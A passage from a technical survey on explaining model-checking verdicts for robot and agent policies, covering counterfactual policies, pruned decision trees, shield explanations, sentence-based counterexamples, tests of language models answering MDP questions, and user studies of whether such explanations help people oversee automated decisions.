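The nearest policy that meets the limit often has no safety margin, because adding one would require a larger change to the original. When the robot chooses "fast" with probability 10/17, its crash probability is exactly the limit of 0.1. If "fast" actually crashed in 11.3% of attempts instead of 10%, the robot's crash probability would be 0.109 and the repaired policy would fail. Searching with a stricter limit avoids this, as does choosing "slow" every time, because the robot then never takes the risk of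 "fast".

Advice given as probabilities is also hard for a person to follow. Software can choose "fast" in 10 of 17 cases, but a loan client who has to rework an application either resubmits it or doesn't. "Always resubmit" is easier to follow and lowers the probability of ending up without a loan to 0.145, which is lower than under the nearest policy. This advice assumes that the bank keeps treating resubmitted applications as before. The bank might become stricter if many clients followed it, and Kobialka and colleagues leave such reactions to future work.

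If the limit is below the minimal probability, no policy change can reverse the verdict. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) look for the smallest change to the problem itself, though only for planning problems without probabilities. In their example, a driver can't make any deliveries because the truck is at the depot and the driver is at a coffee shop with no way to get there. The solution is to start the driver at the depot. We can also change the robot's problem to meet a limit of 0.04. Lowering the hall's crash probability from 0.05 to 0.04 would be enough if the robot always chose "hall". Improving only "slow" would require a crash probability of 0.0375, because one in five attempts to enter the corridor still ends in the hall.

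## Turning the explanation into rules and sentences

A developer would rather read a few rules, such as "drive slowly on a wet floor", than a policy table with one action for every state. Similar states often share an action, so one rule can replace many rows, but a shorter description can also omit an important exception.

### Learning a tree from a policy table

A *decision tree* is a set of yes-or-no questions about the state. Each inner node holds a question, and each leaf names an action. To find the action for a state, we start at the top and follow the answers down to a leaf.

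Suppose the robot's corridor has four segments, each with a dry or wet floor, which makes eight states. Under the policy, the robot drives slowly on every wet floor and on the dry floor of segment 4, where there is a door. It drives fast in the other three states.

Finding the smallest tree for a table is NP-complete, so tools use a simple procedure that usually gives a reasonably small one. If all the states in the table have the same action, the procedure creates a leaf. Otherwise it picks the question that best separates the actions, splits the table by the answers, and repeats on both parts. *Entropy* is a common measure of how mixed the actions in a part are. It is 0 if all the states share an action and 1 if they are split evenly between two.

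| Question | States with answer yes | States with answer no | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the floor wet? | 4 slow | 3 fast, 1 slow | 0.41 |
| Is the segment 3 or lower? | 3 fast, 3 slow | 2 slow | 0.75 |

The procedure checks the floor first, then checks the segment if the floor is dry. The finished tree has five nodes (two checks and three leaves).

Trees that reproduce a table exactly grow large because exceptions need their own questions. If the door were in segment 2, the tree would need two questions to separate that segment from its neighbours and would have seven nodes. Many exceptions in a computed policy are meaningless, but an exact tree still has to reproduce them. The table names one action even where several are equally good, and it names an action for states that the policy never reaches.

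### Dropping decisions that do not matter

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shortens the table before learning the tree. Given an MDP, a requirement and an allowed loss ε, the tool builds a tree whose probability of meeting the requirement from the initial state is within ε of the best possible.

The tool can start from a table that can list several optimal actions per state, which makes it easier to find one action that suits many states. For example, if the robot has to crash as rarely as possible, the table lists both actions in the depot but only "slow" in the corridor.

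When the robot has to reach a target, listing every optimal action can lead to a tree that never gets it there. If the robot also had the "wait" action, waiting once would not reduce the number of deliveries, so "wait" would be on the list, and a tree could then keep the robot waiting in the corridor forever. For such requirements, the tool uses the idea behind the ranks in certificates and lists only optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the run closer to the target.

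It then removes four kinds of states from the table:

- states in which every available action is on the list
- states that no policy consistent with the table can reach
- states from which every policy is certain to reach the same later state
- states from which the best and the worst policy differ by less than ε

The robot's table omits the depot, where both actions are optimal, and the hall, which has only one action. The one remaining row pairs the corridor with "slow", so the tree is a single leaf. Where the robot can't take that action, it picks an available one at random. The tree therefore means "drive slowly whenever you can, and otherwise do anything", and following it gives the minimum crash probability, 0.05. An exact tree for the policy that picks "hall" and "slow" would need five nodes, because that policy takes a different action in each of the three places.

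Only the last of the four rules can make the probability worse, and its losses do not accumulate, however many states the tool removes. When a run reaches its first state removed under this rule, the probability gets worse by at most ε whatever the policy does from there on, and this bound already includes the effect of any removed states that come later. The average loss over all runs is therefore also at most ε.

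In the tests described below, less than 1% of a model's states remained in the table on average.

The tool describes a best or worst policy the model checker has computed, not a policy someone else has trained. It can still help explain a failure. For the robot's highest crash probability, it would produce a three-node tree that picks "corridor" in the depot and "fast" elsewhere, which is the policy most likely to cause a crash.

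### Allowing a small loss

Because the tool checks the finished tree, it can also take shortcuts that might degrade the policy too much. It may stop splitting a part of the table when most, but not all, of its states have the same action, and then choose the leaf's action by a vote among all the states in that part. The votes can have equal weight, or a state's vote can count for more if simulated runs visit the state often, if the best and worst policies from there differ greatly in value, or if its best and worst actions do.

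After learning, the tool prunes the tree. For each question whose two answers both lead directly to leaves, it tries replacing the question with a single leaf. It model-checks each resulting tree, keeps the one that loses least, and repeats this until any further cut would lose more than ε. This takes many model-checking runs, so in their experiments Kinská and colleagues pruned only trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

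Storm checks the finished tree as a policy for the original MDP. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool cuts back on the shortcuts and relearns the tree, repeating this until the loss is within ε or no shortcuts remain.

In the paper's example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a place that needs repair without hitting an obstacle. It can move in four directions, but every move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead.

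| Tree for the hillside robot | Nodes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| exact tree for an optimal policy (dtControl 2) | 33 | none |
| after removing irrelevant decisions | 21 | none |
| with ε = 0.001 | 5 | at most 0.001 |

The optimal policy never visits the leftmost column, so what to do there is one of the irrelevant decisions. Under the five-node tree, the robot moves up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down.

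### How the trees compare with those of other tools

Kinská and colleagues compared their tool with three others on 38 benchmarks, most of them with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. dtControl 2, the tool's predecessor, builds exact trees. dtPaynt searches for trees of the smallest possible depth, and dtNESt uses dtPaynt to shrink parts of a tree from dtControl 2.

| Tool | Its trees compared with the best from dtControl 2+ε |
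|---|---|
| dtControl 2 | always larger, and more than 100 times larger on 12 benchmarks |
| dtPaynt | solved only 15 benchmarks, with larger trees on 9 |
| dtNESt | never smaller where both tools finished; at least twice as large on 23 benchmarks and about ten times as large or more on 10 |

The comparison favours the new tool because "best" means the smallest tree from twelve configurations. But three selected configurations, which together had the same 20 minutes as dtNESt, also produced smaller trees with few exceptions. Part of the advantage comes from the allowed loss. dtControl 2 can't use it, and Kinská and colleagues ran dtNESt without it because dtNESt mostly failed or produced larger trees with it.

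Kinská and colleagues call a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes. Their tool found such a tree for 15 benchmarks with no loss, 28 with a loss of one in a million and 30 with a loss of 0.01. The increase from 15 to 28 may partly come from rounding. With no loss allowed, the tool failed on several benchmarks because the policy that Storm had returned as optimal did not pass a second check.

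With a loss of 0.01, the tree for 18 of the benchmarks is a single leaf. One action, with random choices wherever it isn't available, is nearly optimal in these models. This reflects the benchmarks as much as the tool, since many of them involve choices that hardly affect the result. In one protocol, for example, processes pass tokens around until only one token is left. The dtControl 2 tree has 1,317 nodes and the dtNESt tree has 719, but every policy succeeds with probability 1. A developer who learns this can stop looking for the decision that makes the protocol work.

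### What a five-node tree omits

The hillside tree leaves out exceptions where the optimal policy would move the robot to the right. The tree sends the robot up in those places too, where it risks sliding into an obstacle. At most one extra run in 1,000 fails as a result.

The effect of increasing ε is clearer in a model of two stations sharing a channel, where the aim is to deliver all messages as quickly as possible. At ε = 0.000001, the tree has five nodes, and one of its branches handles collisions. At ε = 0.01, it has three nodes and no collision branch.

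How much this matters depends on how people use the tree. If the robot follows the tree, the tree is the policy, and the final check covers everything the robot does, including its mistakes in rare states. If the robot follows the original policy, the tree only describes that policy, and an overseer who uses it to predict the robot can be wrong in states where the tree omits an exception.

The omitted cases have little effect on the overall probability, but they can still be the dangerous ones. Suppose the safest policy for a machine leads to an accident in 5 of 10,000 runs. The machine enters an unusual state in 20 of 10,000 runs, and the wrong action there raises the accident probability from 0.05 to 0.5. Leaving out this exception raises the overall accident probability by 0.002 · 0.45 = 0.0009, which an ε of 0.001 allows. But a machine that follows the resulting tree has 14 accidents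 in 10,000 runs, nearly three times as many as under the safest policy. A person reading the tree would also not learn that the unusual state needs a special response.

So ε has to be small compared with the risk in question. If the highest probability of an accident is below ε, every policy is within ε of it, and the pruning step returns a trivial tree that doesn't explain how the accident could happen. For example, an assessor would get such a tree by allowing a loss of 0.01 when the maximal probability of the accident is 0.005.

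The guarantee also applies only to runs from the initial state. If the robot's table contains the policy that picks "hall" and "slow", the tool can drop the corridor as unreachable and return the single leaf "hall". From the depot, this tree achieves the minimum of 0.05. But if somebody pushes the robot into the corridor, it chooses between "fast" and "slow" at random on every attempt and crashes with probability 0.1, twice the probability under "slow". A developer can guard against this by printing, next to the tree, the omitted states with the largest gaps between their best and worst actions.

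A smaller tree also doesn't help if the reader can't understand the questions at its nodes. Some requirements, such as visiting several places in a fixed order, need a policy with memory, and the tool numbers the memory states. A question such as "is the memory state 2 or lower?" means nothing to a reader, and the numbering may change each time the tool runs. Kinská and colleagues themselves call the interpretability of such trees questionable.

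### Why a shield blocks an action

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) organises its explanation around the dangerous states instead of describing a whole policy. It explains a *shield*, a component that blocks actions whose computed risk exceeds a limit. A policy that learns by trial and error can then choose freely among the remaining actions.

An action's risk is the probability of violating the safety requirement if the policy takes this action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards, as in the gap between the best and the worst action. The developer can also limit the calculation to a fixed number of moves. Without such a limit, "fast" has a risk of 0.125 and the robot's other actions have a risk of 0.05. Each state then falls into one of four classes:

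| Class | Meaning | Robot, limit 0.1 | Robot, limit 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | every action respects the limit | depot, hall, done | done |
| critical | some actions respect the limit and others don't | corridor | none |
| dangerous | no action respects the limit, but nothing has gone wrong yet | none | depot, corridor, hall |
| unsafe | the requirement is already violated | crash | crash |

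In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action.

The explanation has three levels. The first is a decision tree that gives the *class of the current state*. For the robot with a limit of 0.1, it classifies the corridor as critical. The second level gives the *permitted actions*, with a separate tree for each leaf of the first tree that represents critical or dangerous states. In the corridor, the only permitted action is "slow".

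The third level shows the *consequences of a blocked action*. Under the same assumption of safe behaviour afterwards, it lists the most probable paths to a violation until their total probability exceeds the limit. For "fast", these are an immediate crash (0.1) and a failed attempt followed by a crash at slow speed (0.5 · 0.05 = 0.025), which total 0.125. The tool finds the paths with the same shortest-path method used for path counterexamples and merges their common beginnings into a tree.

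In one of the paper's experiments, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes and slips in 5% of its moves. The limit is 0.075. At one position, the shield blocks the move north, and the third level shows paths into a hole with a total probability of 0.08.

The shield calculates the risk of each action by assuming careful driving afterwards, so an overseer should not read the shield's limit as a limit on the whole run. If the robot's limit were 0.13, the shield would classify the corridor as safe and allow "fast" on every attempt. The policy under test would then crash with probability 0.17, because it never drives carefully.

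#### Tree sizes

Rieder and colleagues use the number of nodes as their measure of explainability. For a self-driving car on a highway and an aircraft taxiing along a centre line, they report:

| Setting | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | First-level tree | Second-level tree, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
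| three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The paper's appendix gives different sizes for the largest setting, slightly below 70 nodes for the first level and 36 for the second. By either count, the trees are far smaller than the 232,216-entry table.

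Splitting the explanation into levels helps less consistently. The first-level tree and an average second-level tree together are smaller than the single tree in three settings and slightly larger in the other three. The large reductions occur in the two settings with variable speed, where a single tree would be hardest to read. With two lanes and variable speed, however, the average hides a second-level tree with 81 nodes because the others are small.

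The small sizes depend on questions that the developers wrote by hand. On the lake, one such question is how far away the nearest hole is. On the highway, one is how much distance to the next car would remain, beyond a safety margin, if the agent accelerated. Such a question can replace many questions about speeds and positions, but the reader then has to know its formula. Rieder and colleagues found that, with three lanes and variable speed, one more tailored question would drastically shrink the first tree but would require more detailed knowledge of driving.

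The first tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so every state that meets the conditions on a path belongs to the class at its end. Those conditions may not cause the danger, because the learning algorithm chooses questions by how well they separate the states. The classification is also only as accurate as the model. In the largest highway setting, the car still crashed a few times during training with the shield, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the model.

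The study involved no human participants, and Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work. Their results show that the trees are small, but not whether people understand them or make better decisions with them.

### Turning a counterexample into sentences

Some readers prefer sentences to a tree. *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) describes a witnessing subsystem in sentences of the form "The robot (action) when (condition)". For our robot and a limit of 0.1, two sentences are enough: "The robot enters the corridor when in the depot" and "The robot drives fast when in the corridor".

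The method searches for the subsystem and its description together, and minimises the number of sentences. It resembles the search for the smallest set of commands, but a sentence can cover any states that share an action and a condition. The mixed-integer program has a switch θ(s, a) for each action in each state, a switch μ(a, c) for each possible sentence with action a and condition c, and a number x(s) for the probability of reaching the target within the subsystem:

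minimise Σ μ(a, c), subject to

- x(initial) > limit, and x(s) = 1 for every target state
- x(s) ≤ 1 − θ(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every action a in a non-target state s
- x(s) ≤ Σ θ(s, a), summed over the actions in s
- θ(s, a) ≤ Σ μ(a, c), summed over the conditions c that hold in s

The second line limits a state's number only for the action that the policy chooses, since θ = 0 for every other action, which makes the right-hand side at least 1. The third line removes a state if the policy chooses no action there. The last line requires a sentence for every chosen action. A separate procedure then orders the sentences by when the robot would reach the states they describe.

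In the paper's small example, a warehouse robot moves on a nine-cell grid, and its probability of entering the human zone must not exceed 0.3. With five actions and twelve conditions, there are 60 possible sentences. Describing each of the counterexample's six states separately takes six sentences. The program needs only four, because the robot moves south in all three of the states north of the pick-up area. According to the four sentences, the robot moves south when north of the pick-up area, east when west of it and north when inside it, and stops in the human zone.

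These sentences describe the plan but not how it fails. The human zone lies just east of the pick-up area, and in this counterexample the robot can enter it only from there. Since the robot is trying to move north at that point, it must enter the human zone because a move goes wrong. The template cannot express accidents or probabilities, so the sentences omit the event that the reader most needs to know about. Adding "but one move in ten goes astray" would help the reader more than making the explanation a sentence shorter.

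A sentence can also be too broad. Feng and colleagues point out that the robot needs to move south only in the cells that the sentence covers in the counterexample, not in every cell north of the pick-up area. A reader who takes the sentence as a general rule could predict the wrong move in other cells.

On five larger maps, with 100 to 2,500 cells, the program produced three sentences each time and took at most 33 seconds. A program that minimises the number of states rather than sentences ran out of time after an hour on the three largest maps. But fewer sentences can mean more states. On the 400-cell map, the three sentences describe 39 states, while the smallest subsystem has 19. Feng and colleagues measured the number of sentences and the running time, but did not test the sentences on readers.

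The published conditions also allow the circular values that certificates have to rule out. If our robot had the "wait" action, the program could return two sentences, about entering the corridor and waiting there, as evidence of a crash probability of 0.8. Model checking the chosen policy would detect the error.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

A large language model can explain a decision in ordinary prose and answer follow-up questions, but it may make false claims about the system. Gross and Spieker test this by asking language models questions whose exact answers Storm can compute. Each prompt describes an environment in words, specifies one state, a pair of states or a set of states, and asks one of ten types of question. The prompts don't include Storm's results.

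For the robot, with delivery as the goal, the questions and correct answers could be:

| Type of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| probability of success | How likely is delivery from the corridor, at best? | 0.95 |
| bottleneck | Must every successful run pass through the corridor? | no |
| best action | What is the best action in the corridor? | "slow" |
| worst action | What is the worst action in the corridor? | "fast" |
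| full ranking | How do the corridor's actions rank? | "slow", "fast" |
| bottleneck in a set | Is the corridor or the hall a bottleneck? | no |
| dead end in a set | Does either the corridor or crash make delivery impossible? | yes, crash |
| more promising state | Is delivery more likely from the hall or from crash? | the hall |
| safer state | Is the corridor or crash safer? | the corridor |
| which state is the bottleneck | Must every successful run pass through the depot or the hall? | the depot |

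The test used three open-weight language models and seven environments small enough for exact model checking, with up to 20 cases for each type of question. Gross and Spieker chose cases that should be difficult, such as two states with almost the same probability of success. The average scores were:

| Environment | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen lake | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
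| wolf, goat and cabbage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| water jugs | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| pick-up and delivery | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| stock trading | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| job scheduling | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| dam control | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| average | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step before answering, was clearly the best on average, but its results varied widely. It was almost perfect on two classic puzzles, which it may have seen in training. In job scheduling, it named the best action in 25% of the difficult cases, compared with 30% for random answers. An overseer can't tell from the prose whether a case is one the model handles well or badly.

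The hardest questions were whether a set contains a dead end (0.59 on average across all the models), which action is worst (0.60) and whether a set contains a bottleneck (0.63). The easiest was which of two states is the bottleneck (0.72). This is not reassuring, because a safety assessor would ask about dead ends and worst actions first.

Gross and Spieker write that a probability counts as correct only if it equals Storm's value. But random answers score between 0.45 and 0.75 on these questions. Exact matching could hardly produce such high scores, so close answers presumably received partial credit. An average of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were right. In four environments, every score for the more promising and the safer state is exactly 0 or 1, even for random answers, which suggests that each score is based on very few cases. These scores are a large part of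 why the smallest model's result is below chance. With randomly chosen cases, it scored 0.55, about the same as random answers (0.54).

Choosing difficult cases had only a modest effect overall. It lowered the score in 75 of 220 comparisons, raised it in 61 and made no difference in 84. Gross and Spieker acknowledge this and several other limits. The results may not carry over to larger tasks or to proprietary models, which they didn't test. They wrote the prompts by hand, and describing the same environment differently can change the scores. They recorded only one answer per question, so the test doesn't show how much a model's answers vary.

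The questions are also about the best possible behaviour, not the policy being explained. A language model could correctly answer that "slow" is the best action in the corridor and still make up a reason why the policy drives fast. Gross and Spieker therefore treat passing as a necessary condition for a trustworthy explainer, and hope the results also indicate how far to trust one where no formal model exists.

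Where a formal model does exist, the developer can compute the risks of 0.125 for "fast" and 0.05 for "slow" with a model checker and use the language model only to put them into words. A program can then check that both numbers appear unchanged in the text, but a person still has to check that the text correctly explains what they mean, including the assumption that the robot drives slowly after its first attempt.

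## Whether explanations help people oversee automated decisions

Researchers have judged most of the explanations described so far by their size, computation time or mathematical correctness. These measures don't show whether reading an explanation helps an overseer make better decisions. Testing that requires experiments with people and a definition of a better decision.

### What counts as help

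An explanation might help the robot's overseer with four tasks:

- *detecting* an unsafe policy and refusing to approve it
- *locating* the fault, which means naming "corridor" or "fast" as the decision to change
- *predicting* behaviour, such as what the robot does after a failed attempt in the corridor
- *intervening* at the right time, by slowing the robot down in the corridor and leaving it alone in the hall, where it has no safer option

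If the verdict is correct and the requirement is the right one, an overseer can detect a violation without an explanation, because 0.17 is above the limit of 0.1. An explanation can improve detection only when the verdict is wrong or leaves something out. For example, the policy that waits in the corridor forever meets the crash limit but delivers only 19% of parcels. An overseer who reads "wait in the corridor" may notice the problem.

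A measure of how well people detect unsafe policies must also count the safe policies they reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every unsafe one. Suppose an explanation raises the share of unsafe policies rejected from 60% to 80%, but also raises the share of safe policies rejected from 20% to 40%. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is the unsafe share minus the safe share, after converting each to a position on the standard normal curve. It is about 1.1 both with and without the explanation, so the explanation has made people more suspicious but no better at telling safe policies from unsafe ones.

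Experiments can also test judgement more indirectly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes a prediction test in which people watch videos of an agent that starts in one room, then answer questions about how well it performs when it starts in another. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants give feedback to an agent in a small grid world and then assess its updated policies, a task that resembles approving a new version of a system.

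Many studies instead ask people how well they understood an explanation or how much they trust it. These ratings matter if people won't read explanations they dislike, but they don't measure how well people oversee decisions, and more trust is an improvement only when the system is trustworthy.

### What people say they find useful

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tested explanations of MDP policies on 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A *contrastive* explanation gives a reason for taking one action instead of another. Theirs use three ingredients:

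- *Selectiveness* restricts the explanation to critical states, where the gap between the best and the worst action exceeds a threshold.
- *Responsibility* compares the effects of the actions available in a state, as in "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route."
- *Constrictiveness* measures how many critical choices an action leaves open for later.

Responsibility here is an action's value minus the lowest value available in the same state, so it is unrelated to Shapley shares. For the robot in the corridor, "fast" would score 0.075, the difference in value between the two actions available there, and "slow" would score 0.

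Participants saw three maps, each with an optimal route and seven versions of the explanation, one of which was no explanation. They rated how well they understood each version and how much they trusted that it was correct. Giving a reason for an action raised self-rated understanding. A reason based on responsibility also raised trust, but one based on constrictiveness had little effect on trust.

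The selective version received lower scores on both ratings but took less time to read. When asked to choose, 57.7% preferred a description of every step and 26.3% preferred the selective version. The omitted steps did not affect the route's quality, so people had no better reason to trust the longer text, yet they trusted it more. Chen and colleagues suspect that it merely appeared better supported.

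The explanation that combined all three ingredients did not raise understanding as predicted, although people read it faster than the full description. The statistical tests treat the 2,100 ratings as independent even though each person gave 21 of them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The main limitation for oversight is that every route was optimal, so the study can't show whether participants would have trusted an explanation less if the route had been bad.

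*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations that gave a robot's probability of success with explanations that gave a *Q-value*, the learning algorithm's estimate of future reward. Participants saw the robot before and after an action and read its answer to a question such as why it had moved to the right. The researchers excluded 45 of the 228 participants for finishing in less than five minutes, which left 183.

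| Self-rated expertise in machine learning | Participants | Usefulness of Q-values (0 to 10) | Usefulness of probabilities (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 84 | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| high | 22 | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The participants with low expertise also slightly preferred answers that compared two actions (7.88) to answers about one action (7.25). This suggests that non-experts welcome at least the form of a sentence such as "driving fast carries a crash risk of 12.5%, driving slowly 5%".

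But the participants performed no task with the explanations, so the ratings don't show that the probabilities helped them do anything. Some of the probabilities were also calculated directly from Q-values. One of the methods estimates the probability as ½ · log₁₀(Q / R) + 1, cut off at 0 and 1, where Q is the Q-value and R is the total reward for finishing the task. With Q = 0.621 and R = 1, this gives 89.7%, the figure in one of the explanations. The corresponding technical explanation gave 0.621. The percentage contains no more information than the Q-value, and participants couldn't check whether the robot succeeds in 89.7% of such cases.

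### Finding out why a robot stopped

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, gave people something to do. A simulated robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter and stopped because of one of six faults. Participants had to identify the cause and choose a remedy. They first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with one of these explanations:

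| Group | Explanation when the robot can't see the object |
|---|---|
| no explanation | none |
| action | the robot could not find the object |
| action and context | the same, because the object is hidden from view |
| action and history | the robot finished scanning but could not find the object |
| action, context and history | the robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view |

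Das and colleagues recruited 80 people and excluded the ten who made no mistakes in the first part, which left 13 to 15 per group. They measured how much each person's f-score improved between the two parts.

Explanations with context led to better diagnoses than no explanation (p = 0.0012) or explanations that only described the actions (p = 0.014). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions compared had the same effect. Explanations with context also led to better remedies than no explanation (p = 0.007). The fullest explanations were especially valuable for internal faults, such as a controller error, which people can't see in the scene.

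This is good evidence that naming a failed action is not enough and that people can act on a correct diagnosis. A verdict alone has a similar weakness, because it identifies the failure but not the reason. However, the fullest explanation nearly gave participants the answer to the question they were asked, which a model checker's output rarely does. As the robot example shows, either of two decisions could be the one to change, and a reader given a path list or subsystem must still choose between them. The robot in the experiment had also already stopped, so participants did not have to detect a problem.

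In a second study, 41 people diagnosed failures in an office, some with explanations generated by a neural network trained only on kitchen scenes. These explanations improved diagnosis compared with no explanation (p = 0.0005), but the improvement in remedies was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The network's explanations did about as well as handwritten ones, although groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to establish that the two are equally good.

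Ten trained versions of the network explained the office scenes correctly 82% of the time on average. Das and colleagues used the best version. They did not separately analyse how people responded when the network named the wrong cause, so their analysis does not show whether people follow a wrong explanation.

### Predicting what a team of robots will do

Three studies by Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng test explanations of policies that control several agents at once. Most of the questions concern robots that fight fires, remove obstacles and rescue victims.

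Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed 116 people two summaries of a robot team's behaviour: an animation of the most probable path and a chart of the tasks that the robots complete. On average, participants answered 0.9 of 2 questions correctly with the animation and 1.8 with the chart. Yet they rated the animation at least as highly for understanding, reliability and trust. The only significant difference in the ratings was for completeness, where the chart scored higher. A developer who asked users which summary they understood could easily have chosen the animation, even though it led to fewer correct answers.

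The same participants also read answers to questions such as when a robot rescues the victim. With explanations that included only relevant conditions and named the robots that had to cooperate, they answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly on average, compared with 2.3 for explanations without this filter. The statistical tests again treat every answer as coming from a different person, but the differences are large enough that this is unlikely to reverse the result.

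The experiment closest to explaining a model checker's verdict is *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023). A user proposes a plan that differs from the robots' usual one and asks why they don't follow it. The method works as follows:

1. It builds an MDP from observed runs of the policy.
2. The model checker PRISM tests whether any path through this MDP follows the proposed plan, which means that the probability of following it is above zero.
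3. If there is none, the method simulates more runs from promising states, in case the first runs missed a way to follow the plan.
4. If the plan still fails, it finds the first task that fails and compares the states in which the robots complete that task with all the others. The shortest condition that separates them becomes a sentence.
5. It corrects the plan accordingly and checks it again, until it has explained every failure.

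In the paper's example, the plan fails because the fire must be out before the robots can remove the obstacle, and because robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. Participants read the explanation and were then asked whether a third plan was possible. It is not, because although the robots put out the fire first, robot I tries to rescue the victim alone.

The 88 participants answered 3.1 of 4 such questions correctly on average, but only 0.6 with explanations from an older method adapted to teams. Choosing at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure" would have averaged 1.3, so the older explanations either misled people or made many of them answer "not sure".

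The older method explains only the first failure and can miss the need for cooperation. Participants who read its explanation of the third plan lacked the fact they needed. The result therefore shows how much harm an incomplete explanation can do. It does not show how much a complete explanation adds to the verdict, because no group received the verdict alone. Path counterexamples can also leave out important information. For example, the robot's shortest list of paths omits the hall.

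Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study teams in which each robot acts on its own observations. This makes the order of some tasks uncertain, and the explanations include that uncertainty. For example, task A must be complete before task C, and task B "may" need to be. They compare these explanations with ones produced by applying a single-agent method to each robot separately.

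| What participants received | Participants | Result | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| summary of the team's behaviour | 20 | 4.25 of 6 correct, compared with 3.1 | 0.96 |
| answers to "when" questions | 21 | more correct predictions | 2.16 |
| answers to "why not" questions | 21 | more correct predictions | 2.96 |
| answers to "what next" questions | 21 | more correct predictions | 2.69 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, and by convention a value of 0.8 already counts as large. The extra "may" conditions did not slow participants down. This is encouraging for oversight, since an overseer needs to know which parts of an explanation are uncertain. But the participants' scenario had only four robots and four tasks. In a computer test with four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, the explanation contained 153 conditions, all of them uncertain, and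 nobody tested whether people could use it.

The values above 2 also need a cautious reading, because the comparison explanations omitted information about teamwork and uncertainty that the questions asked for.

### Checking a specification by hand

Many papers on formal methods claim that people can understand a formal specification and use it to check a system. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this claim in *STL*. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claim people can interpret specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone besides the paper's own authors.

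In their own experiment, 62 people saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether no plan could meet it, or whether it allowed plans with which blue could lose. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

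The average score was 45%. Half the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were mostly right about valid specifications but mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss, with large effects in both directions (d = 0.82 and −1.12). They were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The 13 people who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but their confidence was very high and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

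Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan. In the terms of the first section, they would have checked a claim about *some* plan when the question was about *every* plan. A model checker avoids this mistake, but it can't check whether the requirement matches what people want.

The format made no significant difference to the score, although participants preferred the text. This is a concern for explanations that rely on trees, since people may struggle to find a dangerous exception even in a small tree. However, the trees in this experiment described constraints on plans, and reading a policy's next action from a tree is easier. Siu and colleagues also point out that their participants were new to the task and had no sense of how often a specification in this game is valid. Real users are more likely to have such expectations about their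 system, and mistakes would probably have worse consequences for them, so Siu and colleagues don't apply the 45% directly to real robots.

### Which forms lack a test on people

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining learned policies or making them transparent, so there are many methods to test. But none of the studies above measures whether an explanation improves people's decisions once they have been told that a policy exceeds a risk limit. For most explanations of such verdicts, there appear to be no tests on people, only tests of something similar.

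| Form of explanation | Closest test on people | Study |
|---|---|---|
| path counterexample | animation of the most probable behaviour, but not of a failure | Boggess and colleagues (2022) |
| witnessing subsystem | none | |
| certificate | none | |
| importance score | critical states used to shorten a text, without showing the scores | Chen and colleagues |
| share of responsibility | none | |
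| probability-raising cause | none | |
| counterfactual policy | reasons why a proposed plan is impossible | Boggess and colleagues (2023) |
| decision tree | tree of a specification, not of a policy | Siu and colleagues |
| shield explanation | none | |
| sentences | causes of robot faults | Das and colleagues |

### Directing attention or creating false confidence

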